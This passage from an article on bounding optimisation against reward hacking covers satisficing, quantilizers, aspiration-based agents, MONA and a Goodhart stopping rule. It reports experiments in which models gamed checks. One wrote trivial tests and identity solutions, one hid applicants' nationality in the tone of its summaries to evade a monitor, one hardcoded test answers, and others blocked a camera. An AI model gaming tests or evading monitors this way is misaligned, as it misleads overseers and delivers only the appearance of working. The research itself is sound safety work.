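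Developers cannot fully separate reasoning tasks from open-ended tasks, because they usually train one model for both. The model in *GLM-5* goes through reasoning training without a KL penalty before it learns open-ended tasks. If a developer then adds a penalty that uses the current model as its reference, the penalty measures the distance from a model that has already moved away from human text. Any habits the model learned in mathematics and programming, including ways of getting past tests, are part of that reference, so the penalty does not discourage them.

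## Limits on the goal or the planning horizon

Some designs bound optimisation by limiting how much the system aims for, how far ahead its rewards reach, or how long it trains, rather than by measuring its distance from human behaviour or another reference. These limits can remove the incentive for some kinds of reward hacking. Depending on the limit, though, they work only if the designers choose a safe target, have an overseer who judges plans well, or know roughly how wrong the score is.

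### Accepting any action that is good enough

*Satisficing* means taking any option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s to describe how people decide with limited time and information. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* explains the appeal of satisficing for safety. A system that has to make at least nine paperclips on average meets that standard once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, so it has no reason to turn everything else into paperclips.

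A satisficer's goal doesn't rule out the most extreme action, because that action also meets the threshold. If the sales quota is 95, for example, an honest day's figure of 90 fails, while a padded figure of 100 passes. A satisficer can also meet its threshold by building a maximiser or becoming one. That may even be the easiest acceptable plan to find, because the maximiser would then do the rest of the work.

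Sampling from the base distribution fixes this. Suppose the system draws human-like actions at random until one passes the threshold. If each draw passes with probability q, the system is a quantilizer with that q, and the usual limit on harm applies.

With a fixed threshold, however, q depends on how hard the task is. If one salesperson in ten makes the quota in an ordinary month but only one in 1,000 does in a bad month, the limit on harm rises from 10 to 1,000 times the human average. A designer can prevent this by having the system decline the task when too few human attempts would pass.

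### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and colleagues in the SatisfIA project avoid maximisation altogether by giving agents an *aspiration*, a constraint on expected outcomes such as "buy 21 apples on average". More of the measured quantity is therefore not necessarily better. The project's *Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction* (2024) rejects quantilizing over whole policies because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. An aspiration-based agent instead decides one step at a time.

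Hitting a target on average is not safe in itself. The next post, *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, imagines an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial climate and measures success by global mean temperature. It could get the right average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The post's algorithm is designed to allow moderate actions:

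1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest average total it could still gain from each situation and after each action.
2. It gives each action its own target. This is the current target if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one, and another whose target is at or above it.
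4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their average target equal the current one.
5. After seeing the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range.

Suppose a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two packs. If it walks, it always gets there, so it can average 3 to 6 apples. Public transport arrives in time on two days out of three, so the robot can average 2 to 4 apples that way. If it stays at home, it brings none.

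If the robot considers staying and walking, their targets are 0 and 3, so it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack. If it considers public transport, the target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the range. If it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, so it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. Two thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, the original target.

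The post proves that the average total equals the target exactly if the agent's model of the world is correct, the target is achievable, and the task ends without returning to an earlier situation. The probabilities in step 4 preserve the average by design. Step 5 preserves it because an action's range is the probability-weighted average of the ranges that can follow it, plus anything the agent gains on the way.

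*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures. The goal can then be a region of acceptable averages, such as ten apples and oranges in any mix for at most one euro each. The region the agent can achieve may have a complicated shape, so with d measures the agent works inside a simpler region whose corners are the average results of d + 1 reference policies. At each step, it proposes one freely chosen action and one corrective action towards each corner. It shifts and shrinks the target region to fit each proposal, then picks probabilities that keep the average inside the original region while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

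They prove that this method meets any target that overlaps the simpler shape, and that the computation at each step grows only linearly with the number of actions. From numerical experiments, they conjecture that the number of attempts needed to find the reference policies is proportional to d.

The measures can include the probabilities of named events, so a designer could require a false sale on at most 1% of days. But the guarantee covers only what the designers have named and the agent can predict, whereas a quantilizer's limit also covers harms nobody has thought of. If the sales assistant's only measure is the recorded total and its target is 95, it has to pad the total on half its days, as the quantilizer with q = 0.2 does. If it could also reach 100 through a genuine late order, it could meet the target honestly, but forging a sale would satisfy the theorem equally well.

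Dima and colleagues suggest using safety criteria to choose among the many ways of meeting a target. The agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, or that keep its policy close, in KL divergence, to one learned from people. It could also avoid situations with a high "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. In a deterministic world where different choices always lead to different outcomes, this is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. The potential is 6.9 nats for 1,000 possible futures and 13.8 for a million.

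They advise against minimising any of these criteria as far as possible, since extreme optimisation of a safety measure could also have unintended consequences. Instead, the agent chooses actions at random, favouring those that do well on the criteria. There is no proven limit on the harm an agent with these preferences could do. Unlike in KL-regularised optimisation, staying close to human behaviour is only one optional preference among several.

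The approach is also far from practical use. The project assumes a hand-written decision algorithm that is separate from the model of the world, which rules out a single trained network such as a language model. A learned version, described in *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, showed promise when the agent repeatedly chose among a few gambles but fell short in more complex settings. The project also leaves aside the possibility that an agent gets another system to maximise on its behalf, the objection Demski and Garrabrant raised against quantilizers.

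### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. A system can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking first step because it makes a later cheat possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when at least two of the steps are needed and neither is enough alone. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on

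r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the sales assistant first asks the accounts department to loosen its definition of a confirmed sale, then records everything in the inbox. Ordinary training reinforces the request because the recorded total goes up later. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer expects it to be useful. An overseer who sees no point in the request doesn't approve it, even if they don't recognise it as the start of a cheat.

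Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about the present step.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and the solution earned reward mainly for passing them. Ordinary training taught the model to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured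 reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

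The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and to read that tone as a signal to reject. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions. The monitor seems to have made little difference. When the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in its tone.

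The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The table includes results from a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
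| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data that the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath also replaced the exact approval with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended or hacked behaviour. These agents never hacked, but they mostly failed at the task and could barely push a box, so they had little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. The result therefore doesn't settle whether MONA stays safe with a realistic, imperfect overseer. Heath did not repeat the two language-model experiments.

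The original experiments show how MONA can fail. One version of the loan task based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The model soon learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy, and nationality affected decisions again. Delegating the judgement could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without revealing that it would be earned in a way nobody wanted.

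A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Ordinary training did not produce the expected lasting collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### What an overseer can appreciate

A MONA agent is rewarded for future outcomes only through the overseer's forecast of them. If the overseer cannot foresee an action's benefit, training does not reinforce that action. AlphaGo's move 37 initially looked like a blunder to top players, so Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. This restriction has no benefit in Go, where the score is exact, but where the score is unreliable, it also keeps the agent from learning harmful plans that nobody understands.

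An agent trained with MONA can still outperform people, because judging a good plan is usually easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this, in which approval for an action equals the total reward an expert would collect by taking over after it. An agent that always picks the action with the highest approval then earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. Similarly, a chess player could choose each move by judging which one would leave a grandmaster in the best position.

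MONA and quantilizers therefore restrict different actions. A quantilizer rarely takes an action that people would almost never take, even one whose merits they would recognise at once. MONA allows such an action, and the agent may explain its reasoning before the overseer decides whether to approve it. But the agent can then also learn to argue persuasively for bad actions.

Farquhar and colleagues object to KL penalties because distance from an initial policy is not directly connected to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. The criticism is fair, but MONA sets no numerical limit on harm. It maximises within each step, so if the overseer overrates a harmful action enough, the agent takes it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes that action at most 100 times as often as people do.

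In a companion post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model sometimes cheated within a single step by writing code that listed the expected answer to each test, although a penalty on long programs removed any advantage from doing so. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Small steps don't guarantee safety, because a series of steps that each look good might still lead to a harmful result, either by accident or because the model has acquired goals of its own.

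Designers can also reward the agent for outcomes a few steps ahead instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made the agent more competent when the overseer's judgements were noisy, but reward hacking returned when the horizon was too long. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm.

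### Stopping before true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that short-sighted training made the fall in true reward less severe. They mainly propose a rule for when to stop training, which requires designers to know only roughly how far the proxy differs from the true reward.

They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. Each policy is a point in space, and its average reward depends linearly on its position. The proxy and the true reward therefore each have a direction in which they rise fastest, and θ is the angle between these two directions.

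The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if the angle θ between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90°. When training reaches a face, it can only move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower true reward.

Suppose a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward's direction lies on the far side of the proxy's, at an angle of φ + θ from the step. The step then lowers true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as

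cos φ < sin θ

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of the maximum possible in any direction. Training should stop when this share falls below sin θ. If the designers believe that θ is at most 10°, they can continue until the share falls to 17%. With a bound of 30° they have to stop at 50%, and with a bound of 60° they have to stop at 87%.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that true reward, whatever it is, cannot fall before this stopping point as long as θ is within the assumed limit. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks steadily during training, the policy at the stopping point also has the best worst-case result of any policy along the way.

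They tested the rule on thousands of combinations of small simulated environments and rewards. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, true reward never fell, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

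Gao and colleagues locate the peak by measuring true value at several levels of optimisation. The angle rule does not require these measurements and, unlike "Goldilocks' law", it specifies how far to optimise. But θ depends on the rewards in every situation, including those people never encounter, so a score that has proved accurate on human behaviour may still have a large θ. If the true angle is larger than the designers assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating the occupancy measures also takes a lot of computation in large environments.

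The rule could be combined with imitation, because the proof applies to a step between any two policies. If training starts from an exact copy of human behaviour and every step passes the test, the final system does at least as well as people on the true reward. The quantilizer theorem doesn't guarantee this, as the sales example showed. However, every step available from the starting policy may fail the test, and the system would then remain an imitator.
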